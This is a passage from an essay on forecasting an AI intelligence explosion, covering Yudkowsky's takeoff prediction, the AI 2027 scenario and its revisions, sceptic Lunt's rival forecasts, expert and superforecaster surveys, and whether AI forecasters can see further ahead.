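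The prediction about speed covered only an AI that "FOOMs at all", so Yudkowsky's defenders can say that the explosion hasn't started and that the progress of recent years was only the approach to it. Human researchers at Anthropic still direct the work and mostly use AI as an assistant, although The Indian Express quotes METR as seeing signs that fully autonomous contributions "will play a larger role soon". Phil, a reader who commented in 2008, suggested that the approach might happen at a human pace, and so far he has been right.

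This is a fair defence of what Yudkowsky wrote, but it becomes an excuse if his defenders can keep moving the starting point, so they need to set it in advance. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI, uses two milestones that would work. The first is an AI that can take over AI research from people, which the group calls a superhuman AI researcher. The second is an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The antiprediction would succeed if the second milestone followed the first within about six days or after more than 160 years.

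If the second milestone came eight months after the first, the result would favour the narrower scale, which runs from one hour to 1,000 years, over Yudkowsky's by about eight to one. A gap of between six days and 160 years had a 58% chance on the narrower scale and a 7% chance on Yudkowsky's. A gap of two days would favour Yudkowsky's scale, but only by about two to one.

Forecasters who work on the question now have specific reasons to expect months or years, a kind of evidence that the 2008 calculation did not take into account. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a change to its model that accounts for the time needed to retrain an AI with each new method, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. One member of the team also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of his simulations to allow for unforeseen delays.

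### AI 2027

The best-known recent forecast of an intelligence explosion is *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its lead author, Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he wrote a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026. Scott Alexander judged that earlier forecast mostly right in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, but he wasn't a neutral judge, because he also helped write *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo had expected American limits on chip exports to China in 2024, but they came in 2022, and he had predicted a rise in AI-written propaganda that didn't appear.

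In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, AI agents improve gradually during 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to greatly speed up AI research, AI passes the human level around the middle of the year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. The American government draws the AI companies closer, and China steals the leading American model. *AI 2027* states that the team was highly uncertain and hoped the story would "rhyme with reality".

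*My AI Predictions for 2027* (Lunt, 2025), a critique of the scenario, examined one estimate behind its dates, the time between an AI that codes better than people and one that does AI research better than people. The scenario's team gave a 15% chance that this step would take no time, a 25% chance that it would take human researchers two years, and a 60% chance that it would take them five, for an average of 3.5 years. After accounting for help from the coding AIs, the team cut this to 0.3 years, which implies that research would run nearly 12 times as fast as with humans alone.

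Lunt complained that the percentages were guesses. He noted that each was close to 25%, as people's guesses tend to be when they have four cases and little evidence, and he compared this to believing that a lottery ticket has a 50% chance of winning. He has a point, because a different list of cases would probably have produced different percentages and a different date, even if the arithmetic was careful.

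The team has assessed its own forecast twice. In February 2026 it estimated that progress had run at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). By August it had raised that estimate to 70% to 90%. The scenario's chapter on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", had been roughly accurate, and so had its estimate that China's best models would be about six months behind.

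The parts about society did worse. By August 2026 China had not merged its AI projects into a single national effort, as the AI Futures Project had expected it to by the middle of the year. Leading AI companies had not reached the level of security described in the story. The team's largest error was about how much the public would care about AI, although the team suspected it had chosen a poor survey to measure this. The team could extend trends to forecast technology, but it had much less evidence about what governments and voters would do. Forecasts of society after a singularity mostly involve questions of this harder kind.

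The dates themselves have moved a lot:

- When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's own best guess was already 2028, a year later than the story.
- In December 2025 the team's new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had, as AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains.
- A few months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.
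- In November 2026, after METR's report, all the team's forecasters thought that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed things down.

The last change was the largest. TheZvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes team member Eli Lifland, whose median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. The team calculated that, if METR was right, AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. In August, this kind of speedup had lagged well behind most of the team's other measures. Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to a speedup like the one METR found.

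Forecasters can reasonably revise an estimate in both directions, since new evidence can point either way, but they can also overreact to news. Hickman describes a group of forecasters who were asked whether Myanmar would hold national elections in 2023. When the country's military rulers published new election rules and planned to test voting machines, the group's estimate rose from 35% to 58% in less than a month. By December it was close to zero. TheZvi thinks most of the November revisions went in the right direction but worries that some people have gone too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

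In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam disputes the kind of data that such forecasts depend on, and compares the forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about how their own staff use AI. Forecasters often track the longest task, measured in human working time, that an AI can finish with 80% success. At OpenAI, that length grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's earlier chart implied. Naam argues that test designers choose tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. METR's November estimate also came partly from tests, so his objection applies to it too, although he had little comparable data from Anthropic.

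### A sceptic's rival forecast

Lunt also published his own predictions for the end of 2027, a response the scenario was meant to encourage from critics. He expected broad agreement that language models had reached a plateau. He also predicted that AI would not be improving itself in any meaningful way, would make no important scientific breakthroughs except by accident, and would still fail to tell jokes that were both new and funny. He reasoned that language models are good at recall and step-by-step reasoning but bad at the unconscious search for new connections that he thinks produces good jokes and big ideas.

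Lunt has a year left, but several of his predictions have already gone wrong. OpenAI's results on matrix multiplication were an important breakthrough, and they weren't accidental, because the company had set its model to work on open problems. METR's findings count against his predictions of a plateau and of no self-improvement. He may do better on his prediction that AI would raise his own productivity as a programmer by less than 25%. A METR study of programmers, mentioned by the AI Futures Project, found gains of only 4% to 20%, though METR thought those figures were too low because the people who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. Someone would have to pick a panel of judges before marking the prediction about jokes.

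Many of Lunt's predictions were denials, but some were more likely to be right than others. He denied that Chinese spies would steal a leading model and that the president would seriously discuss nationalising AI. Each was one specific event among many possible ones, so denying it was likely to be right even without much argument. He also predicted "no important breakthroughs", which ruled out success in every field of science. That was a strong claim about what AI can do, and it depended on his theory of thinking being right.

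### When forecasters expect human-level AI

Groups of forecasters have mostly expected AI to progress more slowly than it has. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a four-month tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. One question was about AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems did so in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), so the result carried 5.4 bits of surprise for the superforecasters and 3.5 bits for the experts.

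People closer to the technology have made the same kind of mistake. On 14 January 2026, a researcher who now works at METR published predictions for that year. A month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), the researcher called the ones about software engineering much too conservative. TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, expected AI to make research 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026.

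The most recent large survey, reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial AI system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

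News reports can easily misstate the 2050 figure, because it applies only if the system arrives this century. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would put the chance of a system by 2050 at 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%. If their probability were spread evenly between 2050 and 2065, the chance would reach 50% in about 2057.

On a shorter-term question, AI progress was already faster than the same panel had forecast. When the survey began, the best AI could finish software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours, with 80% success. Experts expected the task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model that reached 3.1 hours. In less than three weeks, AI had made more than four-fifths of the progress that the experts expected by the end of the year.

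The survey also came before METR's November report, which led several forecasters to change their dates by years. The gap between 2050 and 2027 is partly due to different definitions, since an AI could take over AI research long before it was the best lawyer, manager and accountant for a reasonable price. But much of the gap comes from disagreement about how quickly automating AI research would lead to an AI that could do all those jobs that well at such a price.

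The panel thought AI could have a wide range of effects on society. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI's importance by 2040 would be comparable to that of electricity, 24% to that of farming and 11% to that of the rise of humans. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers. Both groups treated a singularity by 2040 as uncertain but possible.

### Whether AI forecasters can see further

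AI has beaten people at other intellectual tasks, so it might also beat them at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* describes a disagreement about when AI would match the best human forecasters. Nate Silver had said 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two.

Cowen was much closer. In 2026 the founder of one AI forecasting company told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on a prediction market, where people bet on future events. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander believed him but thought the profit came partly from speed and patience, since an AI can look for badly priced bets all day. In a contest of about fifty questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, humans took the first two places and an AI came third. Alexander concluded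 that the best humans and the best AIs were too close to rank, with AI perhaps slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead elsewhere.

He expects AI to pull ahead soon if its scores keep rising at the recent rate. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI won't outperform trained people by much at forecasting events such as elections, because chance plays a large part in them and people are already near the limit. Alexander found no decisive answer to this argument and thought another year or two of results should settle the question.

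Even if AI clearly won the contests, that wouldn't show it can forecast much further ahead, because the contests use questions that are answered within months, which lets a system learn from its mistakes. Alexander asked two AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centres. They gave it a 1% and a 2.2% chance. He supports such a treaty and rejected both answers, arguing that AI forecasters have little record on strange, long-term questions. He admitted that this was awkward, since he had just recommended trusting them.

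Forecasters who are skilled with short-range questions also have no settled way to divide a long-range one into parts. Hickman, a practised forecaster, estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 16.1% using Carlsmith's six steps and at 1.7% using a colleague's division into motive, means and opportunity. An AI could usefully try hundreds of such divisions in an afternoon and report how widely the answers vary, but it would still need a reason to prefer one division.

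Forecasts are further limited if small errors about a society grow over time. If errors double every two years, a forecaster who starts with a tenth of the usual error can forecast less than seven years (3.3 doublings) further ahead than everyone else. If a singularity then makes everything happen ten times as fast, errors double about every ten weeks, and the same advantage shrinks to about eight months. An AI forecaster would also face the problem Yudkowsky had with Kasparov, because it would have to predict what later and smarter AIs would do.

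Researchers could test long-range forecasting without waiting fifty years by training an AI only on texts written before 1930, asking it for probabilities about life in 1980, and scoring its answers. The AI would have to forecast a world with antibiotics, computers and the contraceptive pill without having read about any of them. A good score would be the first solid evidence that a human or machine can make calibrated forecasts of a society half a century ahead, though only for a period when nothing was smarter than people.
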